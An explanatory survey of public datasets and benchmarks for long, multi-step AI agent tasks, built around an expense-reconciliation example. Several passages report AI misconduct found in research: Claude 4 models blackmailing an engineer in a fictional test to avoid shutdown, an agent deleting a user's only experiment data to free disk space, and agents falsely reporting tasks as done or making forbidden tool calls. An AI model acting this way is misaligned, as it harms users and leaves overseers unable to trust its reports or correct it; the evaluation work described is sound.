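# Public datasets of realistic, multi-step tasks for evaluating AI agents

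## What a dataset of agentic tasks contains

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it stops or exhausts its budget. People give agents work that takes many rounds, such as fixing a fault in a program or matching a month's invoices to orders. To study how well agents do this work, or how they behave while doing it, researchers need collections of tasks. Most of the older collections for language models are single-turn benchmarks, in which the model gets one prompt and a program or a person scores its one reply. An agentic task consists of an instruction, an environment in a set starting state, and a way to judge what the agent did. Since at least 2023, funders and researchers have complained that too few realistic agentic tasks are public.

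### One job written in two ways

A task in a dataset of agentic tasks might be to reconcile a company's employee expense claims for October. Each claim must be checked against the receipts, the card statement and the travel policy before the company pays.

The job could be written as a single-turn question. An employee claims $212 for two nights in a hotel, $64 for one day's meals and $38 for taxis. The policy allows $95 a night for hotels and $50 a day for meals, and sets no limit on taxis. How much should the company pay? The whole test fits in a text file, and a one-line program can check the answer, $278.

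In the agentic version of this task, the instruction is only "Reconcile the October claims and get them ready for payment", and the agent has to find everything else it needs. The forty claims are in an expenses application, the receipts in a shared mailbox, the card charges in a bank portal, and the policy in a folder that also contains last year's version. One claim is for a trip that the company already paid for in September. One receipt is missing, but the employee will send it if asked. Halfway through the work, the finance manager writes that staff at a trade fair may exceed the hotel limit.

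The applications, the files and the two colleagues make up the environment, which is everything, real or simulated, that the agent can observe and change. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its actions, returns the results and manages how much of the earlier work stays in its context. A step is one action and its result, such as opening a receipt or changing a claim's status. A trajectory is the record of the whole run, with its prompts, visible reasoning, actions and results. The verifier is the program, rubric or judge that determines at the end whether the agent did the job.

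The agent's closing message gives the verifier only weak evidence that the task succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an agent may report "All forty claims reconciled" after queuing the September trip for a second payment. The guide also treats every score as measuring the model and the harness together. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likens testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

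Compared with the question about $278, then, the agentic version needs:

- a starting state in which names, dates and amounts agree across the mailbox, the bank and the claims, except where the task's author wants them to differ;
- applications that respond when the agent acts, and that the tester can reset before the next run;
- a harness with tools for reading and changing things;
- someone to answer the agent's questions, usually a second language model playing the employee (a user simulator);
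- a way to deliver the manager's message at the right moment;
- a verifier that inspects the final state, including whatever the agent should have left alone;
- a limit on steps, tokens or time.

Some published tasks are close to this example. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a reimbursement claim in which the agent must extract the right amount from noisy receipts, trace orders through e-mail and a bank account, react to a new message, and ask the user about an inconsistency. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a reimbursement review in which the agent must not act on an expense report that the company has already reimbursed. It scores the final state, compliance with the process rules, and the truth of the agent's own report separately, so readers can tell when an agent reached the correct result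 by a forbidden route. In one *APEX-Accounting* (2026) task, the agent must reconcile a ledger of client cost advances to the general ledger. It gets no list of files and must find the evidence itself.

A trajectory can record behavior that a verifier would miss if it checked only the final state. *CUAWright* (2026) describes a run on the OSWorld reimbursement task in which the agent wrote an 18-line program that opens an e-mail by its subject and a 12-line program that searches the bank, instead of clicking through each e-mail and search. On the review page, the agent found a date range running from December back to November. It traced this to the application sorting dates as text, recorded a display defect, and left the claim unchanged.

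A task's horizon is its length, measured in steps, in tokens or in the hours a skilled person would need. A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another. For example, a harness that lets the agent write its own tools can turn dozens of clicks into one step, but a person would still need the same number of hours.

### Four things that go by the name of dataset

Some datasets contain only task descriptions and supporting files. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and released the prompts and reference files for 220 of them. A researcher can give these to any agent within minutes, but they don't include an interactive environment, such as a bank portal that changes when the agent acts or a colleague who replies.

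A runnable environment supplies those things but takes engineering work. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common way to package benchmarks, compares the requirements of four well-known ones. WebArena, a set of web tasks, runs a private miniature internet on a virtual machine that all its tasks share, and its makers recommend running the tasks one after another. SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, builds a separate container for each task. The first version of OSWorld needs more than 20 GB of memory per agent. GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, ships as plain files, so researchers have to build the search tool and document reader themselves.

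Trajectories are records of past runs. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) distinguishes three origins: people demonstrate a task step by step, a language model generates a plausible sequence of actions, or someone records an existing agent at work. One of the sets it lists holds about 200 recorded runs, and another holds 13,400. Their makers gathered these sets mainly for training, but they are also useful for studying how agents fail. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the materials an agent works with from the trajectory that shows how it used them. A usage log is a trajectory from real use, in which a user set the task for their own purposes. Large public usage logs now exist for coding agents.

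Some of these kinds of data can be used to produce others, but the reverse isn't always possible. Anyone with a runnable environment and money for computing can produce trajectories, but a trajectory doesn't contain enough information to rebuild an environment such as a bank portal, because it records only the pages that one agent opened. A usage log provides authentic instructions, but someone still has to reconstruct the files as they were that day and write a verifier for a goal that the user may never have stated explicitly. A public dataset may therefore not help a researcher who needs a different kind of data.

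### Public, partly held out, private

Datasets vary in how much they make public, and sometimes parts of the same dataset differ too. *OSWorld 2.0* is one of the more open datasets. It releases the tasks, the environment, the rebuilt websites and the agents' trajectories. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 software problems into three sets. Anyone can download 731 of them. The makers keep another 858 private, as a held-out set, so that developers cannot train models on them. The remaining 276 come from code that the makers bought from startups and cannot legally release, so they publish only the scores.

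Dataset builders hold tasks back to guard against contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include public tasks and their solutions. If a model does much better on the 731 public problems than on the 858 similar hidden ones, part of its public score probably comes from memorization. Deng and colleagues also chose public code under licences that make commercial reuse legally awkward, in the hope that developers would leave it out of their training data. Outsiders can't easily check whether this worked.

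Openness can also differ between the parts of a task. Patwardhan and colleagues publish prompts and files, but they recommend having professionals grade by comparison, and each comparison took over an hour. Their free automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

### What "realistic" can mean

The word covers at least four properties, and a reader can check each of them separately.

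Datasets differ in where their tasks come from. GDPval's tasks are based on the actual work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *OSWorld 2.0* describes its workflows as authentic, and its developers did interview practitioners, but about 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. The paper explains that organisations rarely share complete workflows, which contain sensitive data and depend on proprietary tools, so public material leans towards beginners' tutorials and isolated problems.

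Datasets also differ in how faithful their environments are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks environments in five levels, from least to most faithful: recorded logs with no live agent, tools whose replies a language model makes up, isolated environments with structured tools, real tools inside containers, and live websites and services. A higher level is not always better for research, because live sites change their layout and block automated visitors, which makes tests impossible to repeat. Prompts and harnesses can also give away part of the solution. *MultiVerse* (2026) points out that this happens when a prompt names every service the agent will need or a harness offers only the relevant tools. In the expenses example, a prompt that mentioned the September payment would do the same.

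A dataset may also include a simulated user. A real employee answers late, forgets things and misreads the question, but a language model playing the employee may do none of this. *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, has a simulated customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a direct check on it, in which people take the customer's place across 165 tasks while the agent and the scoring stay the same. Any difference in results then comes from the user.

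The last property is task length, and comparisons of length depend on whether it is measured in human time or agent tool calls. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version. One strong agent averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first version.

A dataset can do well on one of these properties and poorly on the next:

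| Dataset | Origin of tasks | Environment | User | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals' own work | Reference files only | None; one full prompt | 7 hours on average |
| SWE-Bench Pro, by Deng and colleagues | Past changes to real software | Working copy of the code in a container | None; added written requirements remove ambiguity | Hours to days for some tasks |
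| *OSWorld 2.0* | Mostly trained annotators | Desktop and 31 rebuilt web services | Simulated, in some tasks | 1.6 hours at the median |

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their tasks are precisely specified and not interactive, whereas in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is.

### Where the complaint came from

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, called for proposals for agent benchmarks. It argued that almost no benchmark tried to measure how well agents could do the difficult, open-ended tasks that make up the work of most professions. Most tested answers to self-contained questions. Of the few built for agents, some used games, and most of the others used simple tasks such as retrieving a fact from a website. Experts who disagreed about the near future of AI could see the same scores without changing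 their minds.

The call set three priorities. The first was construct validity, which means that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Here that was the effect agents would soon have on the world, so the funder preferred tasks from real professions. Second, the hardest tasks had to be consequential, which in practice meant they would take an expert at least a few hours. Third, scores had to rise continuously as agents improved, through partial credit or a range of difficulties, so that a jump from failure to success would not come as a surprise. To get such benchmarks, the funder would accept ones that were expensive to run, hard to score and impossible to repeat exactly, even if they had ten or twenty tasks instead of hundreds. The call closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants, and a new one on capability evaluations followed in February 2025.

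The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, makes a narrower request. It is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the project's research agenda, asks for datasets of problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do research and development. The problems should also show flat or inverse scaling, meaning that more capable models do no better on them, or do worse. The institute says it knows of no prior work on this question.

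That is nearly the reverse of Open Philanthropy's continuous scale. A benchmark on which every new model improves would suit Open Philanthropy but not the British request, so the growth of ordinary agent benchmarks since 2023 does little to meet that request. The request also doesn't specify agentic tasks, so a set of well-chosen questions might satisfy it. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* made a related complaint, that safety research on groups of interacting agents is "bottlenecked" by the need for realistic and reproducible testbeds.

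### The claims inside "few public examples exist"

People who say that public examples are few may mean any of the following, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Few public benchmarks of agentic tasks exist. A count can settle this, and Lacoste and colleagues put the number above 300 in March 2026 and expected it to double by the end of the year. In this plain form the claim is already false.
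2. Few of them are usable. The same authors write that many remain largely unknown because they are too hard to set up. The test is what a university group can run with its own staff and budget.
3. Few are realistic in several respects at once, with an authentic origin, a faithful environment, a believable user and hours of work in the same task.
4. Few stay informative once they are public, because models train on them or recognise them as tests. Comparisons of public with held-out tasks, and of tests with real use, bear on this.
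5. Few recordings of benchmark runs are available, or the available ones omit the reasoning, the tool results or the harness settings that a researcher needs.
6. Few logs of real use are available. The answer may well differ between programming and, say, accounting.
7. Few public tasks suit the study of conduct, meaning whether an agent keeps to rules and reports honestly, as opposed to skill. UK AISI's request is a special case.
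8. Companies hold the best material. This could be true even if all the other claims were false, since a firm that runs an agent for its customers may have thousands of real Octobers on file.

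## Whether single-turn tests can stand in for long tasks

A shortage of public agentic tasks would matter less if researchers could learn the same things from single-turn questions, which are cheap to run and easy to repeat. There are three arguments against relying on such questions. First, errors accumulate over a long task. Second, the agent's actions determine which situations it faces next, so a fixed list of questions can't cover them. Third, some behavior appears only when a model has something to act on.

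### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, independently of the others, and any wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *s*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks, and about 4% of tasks with 318 steps, the strong agent's average on *OSWorld 2.0*.

Real agents notice and repair some of their errors. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten leaves an unrepaired error at only one step in a thousand, so its success rate over 318 steps rises to 0.999^318, or about 73%.

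| Steps that go wrong | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 37% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 10 | 50% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 in 10 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 in 200 | None | 61% | 20% |

A short test can barely detect differences in reliability that matter a great deal over a long task. On 200 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time makes two errors on average and none 13% of the time, while a model that is right 99.9% of the time usually makes none. Their scores would differ by about one percentage point, but on a 318-step task where errors aren't repaired, the first would succeed 4% of the time and the second 73%.

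The steps of real runs are not independent, however. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 recorded runs from software engineering, terminal work and bioinformatics. Every step in the first two fields was labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58%. Part of this increase may come from task difficulty, since a hard task makes errors more likely at every step.

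Because of this kind of clustering, the simple formula, applied to an average error rate, underestimates both how many runs are error-free and how many errors the other runs contain. With the software-engineering figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length in that field) would be error-free, compared with about 43% when the errors cluster.

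Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake, far below nine in ten, although this figure counts whole runs rather than single errors. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software-engineering agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task in 72%, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Asking a model to find the error in a faulty step, as a single-turn test might, would measure whether it notices mistakes, which was a poor guide to recovery in this comparison.

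The harness can also do some of the checking. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a manager sets one subtask at a time, an agent carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, this setup raised success on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 69.7% to 77.2%, a gain that a single-turn test of the model alone would not show.

### How early actions shape later ones

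A single-turn test presents only situations chosen in advance, but in a long task the agent's own actions create some of the situations it faces. In the expenses example, an agent that opens last year's travel policy by mistake will judge all forty claims against the wrong limits, though each judgment may be sound given the policy it read. Forty separate questions, each with the right policy attached, would not reveal this mistake.

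In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents existing benchmark tasks one after another in a single session, so that files and conversation history carried over. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether 130 was enough. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 87% of the time with scripts that checked for missing records. The scripts were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

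An agent may also inherit faulty work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes tests in which a coding agent starts from code that an earlier agent had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests. The second agent gets the original request but isn't told about the first attempt. In one case, it looked through the inherited changes, ran the package's tests and submitted the code without editing any files. The same agent had passed the 11 hidden tests in question when it started from clean code.

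Testing each kind of decision separately and adding up the results may not predict how an agent performs on a long task. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) measured the effect of delegating particular decisions within an agent's workflow, alone and combined. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, delegating decisions about what to do with an object in hand lowered success slightly, from 79.9% to 77.6%. Delegating the search for objects raised it to 89.6%, and delegating both raised it to 97.0%, so the change that lowered success by itself increased it when combined with search. Delegating search along with decisions about when to pick things up gave 82.1%, less than search alone. In one run, the agent reached the right desk but kept declining to take the alarm clock in front of it.

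### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is dependable, so researchers often run each task *k* times and also report *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and *pass^k*, the share on which all runs succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability *p* on each independent run, the expected values for that task are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*, respectively.

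Two agents can both average 50% if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves each task half of the time. Over three runs, the first agent's pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%, while the second's are 87.5% and 12.5%. A programmer with a good set of tests could run the second agent several times and keep the version that works, but a company using it to pay employees' expenses every month could not, because the wrong payments would already have gone out.

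Models with similar average scores can differ in how consistently they succeed. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of 70 problems in building web interfaces, reports three runs per problem for five models. The models averaged 51.5% on its measure of whether the whole application worked. They succeeded at least once on about 75% of the problems and all three times on 27%. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same average, 56.7% and 55.7%, but Sol succeeded all three times on 40% of the problems and Kimi on 20%.

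Longer series are even harder. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test of whether agents can leave the right records twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass on about 12% of attempts. For a 50% chance of passing, it would need a success rate of almost 97%.

Researchers can also measure consistency by repeating single-turn questions. But a model's consistency on short answers may not match its consistency on long runs. Some of the studies below measured both.

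### The same tasks, alone and in sequence

The most informative studies keep the tasks and the scoring the same and change only the setting. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took single-turn benchmark instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, and split each into pieces. One original question is how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the rate, the target and the melting, at most one piece per turn. As a control, they also gave the model all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of spreading the information over several turns.

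The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces, and performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. Their best runs got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot. The design was lenient in that every conversation eventually supplied enough information and stopped as soon as any attempt was correct, which often gave a model several tries. But the study dates from May 2025, and today's models may handle such conversations better. The models also had no environment to work in, so the study shows the effect of several turns but not of an agent's actions.

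*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agentic tasks done separately with the same tasks done in sequence. It uses 98 development goals rebuilt from the histories of seven open-source programs. The agent either received a correct copy of the code before each goal or had to build on its own earlier work. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how much of the old functionality the agent leaves intact. Scores exceeded 80% on separate goals, but the best agent reached only 38% in sequence. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they also broke existing ones and didn't repair them fast enough, so each new goal started from worse code.

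The losses in the *No Reset* experiments were much smaller. Froger and colleagues had agents solve up to 40 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro in one session, but gave them a clean copy of the code for each problem. They also ran sequences of up to 20 tasks on a simulated smartphone. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their scores when tasks were run separately, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. The losses in *SWE-Milestone* therefore probably came more from faulty work that stayed in the code than from the length of the session. But a long history can also lower scores. When the researchers let the agents keep up to a million tokens of the session in view instead of 200,000, all three did worse on the software problems, and DeepSeek fell 15 points below its score on problems run separately.

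Even the models with steady averages became less consistent. Pass^k fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, while pass@k hardly moved. GPT-5.4's average on the software problems changed by 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three runs dropped by 7.6 points.

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) extends the comparison to everyday projects. It has 32 projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages depend on decisions, figures and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No agent completed a whole project. That alone is weak evidence about the effect of length, because an agent that completes 38.5% of subtasks would finish five independent ones in a row less than 1% of the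 time. Better evidence is that agents did substantially worse on a sample of subtasks inside projects than on the same subtasks alone, scored by the same criteria.

All of these comparisons except the conversation experiment are between short and long agentic tasks. They show that even a test with a realistic environment can overstate an agent's ability if the tester resets the environment after each task. Single-turn questions leave out more of what long tasks involve, so they are unlikely to predict performance on them any better.

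### Behavior that needs something to act on

Single-turn questions lack actions as well as length. A model with no tools can describe a bank transfer but can't make one. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that text is harmful because of what it contains, whereas an action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user has granted. Paying an expense claim, for example, may be right or wrong depending on who approved it. They also claim that this authority is absent from the text the model sees. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a prompt or a policy document can state who may approve what.

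Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in conversation carry over to actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, the same request with tools, and the same request with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as using a tool without a required approval or sending private data to an outsider. The five models, all with downloadable weights, refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given the tool version of a request they had refused in chat, they made an unsafe call in 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

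The tool versions of the matched requests named specific tools, and this difference in wording may explain some of the difference in results. The models were also fairly small or old. But a single call was enough to count as a violation, so the effect doesn't depend on a long task. A short test that offers tools and inspects the first call could catch some of these failures, which a text-only test would miss.

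Anthropic found a similar gap in training its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. At the time, most of the data for training the models to behave well was ordinary chat without tool use. The researchers conclude that this data had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents.

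In their later experiments, some chat training did improve conduct in the agentic tests. One dataset contained only conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it cut misconduct in the agentic tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled those tests. Adding tool descriptions to older chat exercises also helped substantially, even though the tools were useless for the requests. So good conduct can transfer from chat to agentic tasks, but it doesn't always, and the researchers could tell which training had worked only by running the agentic tests.

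Some misconduct also occurs during otherwise successful work. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their recorded runs, all unnecessary for the task and three-quarters irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The verifier marked the task as solved. Most models would probably answer correctly if asked whether to delete someone's only copy of their data, but this agent was responding to an error message about a full disk. Benchmarks of agents' conduct try to create such situations on purpose.

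### When a cheap test may be enough

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need long tasks. Newer models tend to beat older ones on many tests at once, so a cheap test could rank them in the same order as an expensive one. One full run of *SWE-Milestone*, for example, costs about $500 with a leading model. The compounding formula supports this view, because if one model has a higher *s* than another, its *s*^*n* is also higher for any task length *n*.

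Agents have improved so much over several years that the choice of test hardly affects how agents released years apart rank. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The length of task that leading agents complete half of the time, measured by how long a person would need, grew from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026.

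Single-turn tests and long tasks can rank models differently when the models differ in how well they repair their errors. A model that errs at one step in 200 would score higher on a single-turn test than one that errs twice as often. But if the first model never recovers from its errors and the second repairs nine in ten, the first would complete 20% of 318-step tasks and the second 73%.

Comparisons of closely matched models suggest that single-turn tests can miss differences that appear in long tasks. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored within four points of one another when given SWE-Bench Pro problems separately, but only DeepSeek did much worse in long sessions. In *SWE-Milestone*, the general model GPT-5.2 scored 23%, while its version specialized for coding scored 13%. *SWE-Residual* reports that the ranking of two agents can reverse when they start from another agent's failed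 work. Rankings can also change with the harness. In *JoyFrontBench*, GLM-5.3 came last of five models with one harness and second with another.

Safety rankings look no more stable. Among the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, almost the highest rate, but made the most unsafe calls when it had tools. Command R refused fewer requests in chat but made the fewest unsafe calls, partly because it seldom used tools, even for harmless requests. All these studies cover only a handful of models, too few to estimate how closely results from single-turn tests and long tasks agree in general. A single-turn test probably separates one generation of models from the next well enough, but it is much less reliable for choosing between closely matched models.

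Describing how an agent behaves is a different aim from ranking it against others. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a payment system needs to know how often it makes unauthorized payments, under what conditions, and whether it reports them. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't provide this information, since the best model available may still be unfit for the job.

Single-turn tests can still rule out models that are too unreliable for long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses elementary prompts to measure how reliably models perform basic skills, because small slips in reading or procedure can make a longer task fail. If a model misreads one receipt in twenty, a researcher can learn that from a few hundred questions, without building a test environment such as a bank portal.

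## Public task sets built by researchers

Writing the instruction is the smallest part of making a long agentic task. Most of the work is building the environment and the verifier, and running trials to check that both are sound. The reimbursement task in *OSWorld 2.0*, which resembles the October expense claims, is a good example because the paper documents it from the receipts to a full agent run.

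### How one task is built

Builders first need to find work to base a task on. XLANG Lab, which led the *OSWorld 2.0* project, tried several ways of doing this. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but cost too much to do in bulk. Questionnaires were quick, but respondents struggled to judge how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details later. The lab also generated many tasks with language models, but these often had unrealistic files and strings of unrelated operations. The lab's annotators therefore drafted most tasks themselves, and a second annotator reviewed each draft. In one task, an academic who attended the NeurIPS 2025 conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and hotels.

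The builders then freeze the environment so that every run starts from the same state. The lab built copies of the websites that the task needs: MailHub for Gmail, VaultBank for an online bank, and ExpenseFlow for Oracle's expense system. The new names keep an agent from opening the real Gmail by mistake after it closes a tab. Each site keeps its contents in a data file that the task writer can edit before a run and the verifier can read afterward. Annotators fill the sites with matching e-mails, card charges and an earlier expense report, using real documents where they can. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99, so an agent can easily copy the wrong figure. According to the paper, artificially generated receipts lack such traps.

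The instruction is one short paragraph that specifies the trip, the kinds of cost and the places to look. This makes the search easier than if the assistant were told only to claim the trip's expenses. The instruction leaves out the account codes, which are in a policy guide, and the employee number and cost center, which appear only in the earlier expense report.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, the annotator who drafts a task also specifies the final state that a correct run should leave, then writes scoring code to check it. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The code reads the final contents of the websites and files, so the agent can do the work in any order.

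Finally, a coding agent writes tests for the scoring code, two people do the whole task by hand, and several leading models attempt it so that the team can look for solutions it didn't expect. The team revises the task if the results conflict, and drops it if it remains ambiguous or impossible. In one recorded run of the reimbursement task, Claude Opus 4.7 took 493 steps across five applications. It gathered much of the evidence for the claim, but got some of the daily allowances and attachments wrong.

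For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to upload finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each professional supplies the input files, the name of the software, the expected result and a way to judge it. Engineers turn this into a program that sets up a virtual machine and scores the agent's output, usually against a reference result that the agent can't see. They send the task back to the professional if anything is missing, and a committee of experts reviews the finished version.

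Each of these methods leaves out some real work. Sun and colleagues reject tasks such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) draws on real users' requests but requires answers that don't change over time. Such rules make scoring more reliable, but they favor work with a stable, checkable result over work in which people must first agree on what a good result is.

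### The older families and where they stand

Early benchmark builders set up controlled websites and desktops where agents could act safely and repeatedly. WebArena has about 800 tasks on six rebuilt websites. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a full desktop in a virtual machine, in programs such as spreadsheets, image editors and browsers. In both, a program checks the state the agent leaves behind. OSWorld's tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications, and leading agents have largely mastered them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, by June 2026. The news site gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4%.

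Builders can get most of what they need for coding tasks from the history of a public program. SWE-bench uses about 2,000 problems that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report is the instruction, the code before the repair is the environment, the programmers' repair is the reference solution, and tests of the repaired code are the verifier. Builders can therefore collect thousands of such tasks, which is hardly possible for expense claims. Terminal-Bench, a smaller set of about 100 tasks, covers command-line work more broadly. Its builders write each task and check the final state of the machine.

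The best agents now score close to the maximum on the original versions of both sets. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset, gentic.news lists Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, 6.4 points behind Claude Fable 5, which implies 95% for Fable 5. Sun and colleagues cite 82% on Terminal-Bench for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Scores are lower on newer versions, which have harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Snorkel AI, a data company that supports several open benchmarks, lists a system called Copilot Fusion at 71.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8%. On SWE-bench CLI, which consists of changes that span several files, Snorkel AI lists a top score of 16.6%, from Claude Opus 5.5. Readers therefore need to know which version of SWE-bench an agent was tested on to interpret its score.

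Some task sets simulate an office with colleagues and shared files. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) says that in TheAgentCompany, the agent does the tasks of an employee at an invented software firm. HandsOffBench also simulates an office.

Customer-service benchmarks have shorter tasks but stricter rules. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks for something, such as a refund, and the agent has to talk to the customer, use the company's tools and follow its policy. *AstronOS* (2026) notes that the verifier then checks the final database. An agent fails if it changes the wrong booking, even if it is polite and plausible. In a later version, τ²-bench, the customer can also act on the shared environment, as a real customer might by restarting a phone.

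### The long-horizon sets of 2026

The table lists these older benchmarks alongside four from 2026. Most of the sizes and human times for the older benchmarks come from Sun and colleagues.

| Task set | Tasks | Horizon | Source of tasks | Verifier | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | About 800 | Minutes of human time | Benchmark builders | Final-state checks | Tasks and websites |
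| OSWorld | 369 | 2 human minutes at the median; about 30 steps | Benchmark builders | Final-state checks | Tasks and virtual machine |
| SWE-bench | About 2,000 | Minutes to hours of human time | GitHub | Software tests | Tasks, code and tests |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | About 100 | Minutes to hours of human time | Benchmark builders | Final-state checks | Tasks and containers |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | 108 | 1.6 human hours at the median; 318 tool calls on average | Mostly trained annotators | Final-state checkpoints; model judges for 12% of the score | Tasks, files, websites, virtual machine, trajectories |
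| AgencyBench | 138, in 32 scenarios | 90 tool calls and 1 million tokens per scenario | 20 AI researchers and developers | Rubrics, scored by scripts or model judges | Tasks and scoring tools |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 1,490 | Hours to weeks of human time | Mainly professionals' past projects | Mostly scripts that compare with a hidden reference | 150 tasks |
| ThinkingBox | 507 | 4 to 9 actions on average, depending on the business | Templates written by researchers | Final database and side effects; rubrics in 30 tasks | Tasks, sandbox, training code |

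*OSWorld 2.0* comes closest to the October example, but few of its tasks have all of the example's features. The agent has to reconcile several sources in 46 of the 108 tasks. New information arrives during the work in only ten, so a researcher studying how agents respond to a manager's late message has few tasks to use, and each has its own peculiarities. Only six tasks test whether the agent asks the user about a gap or a contradiction.

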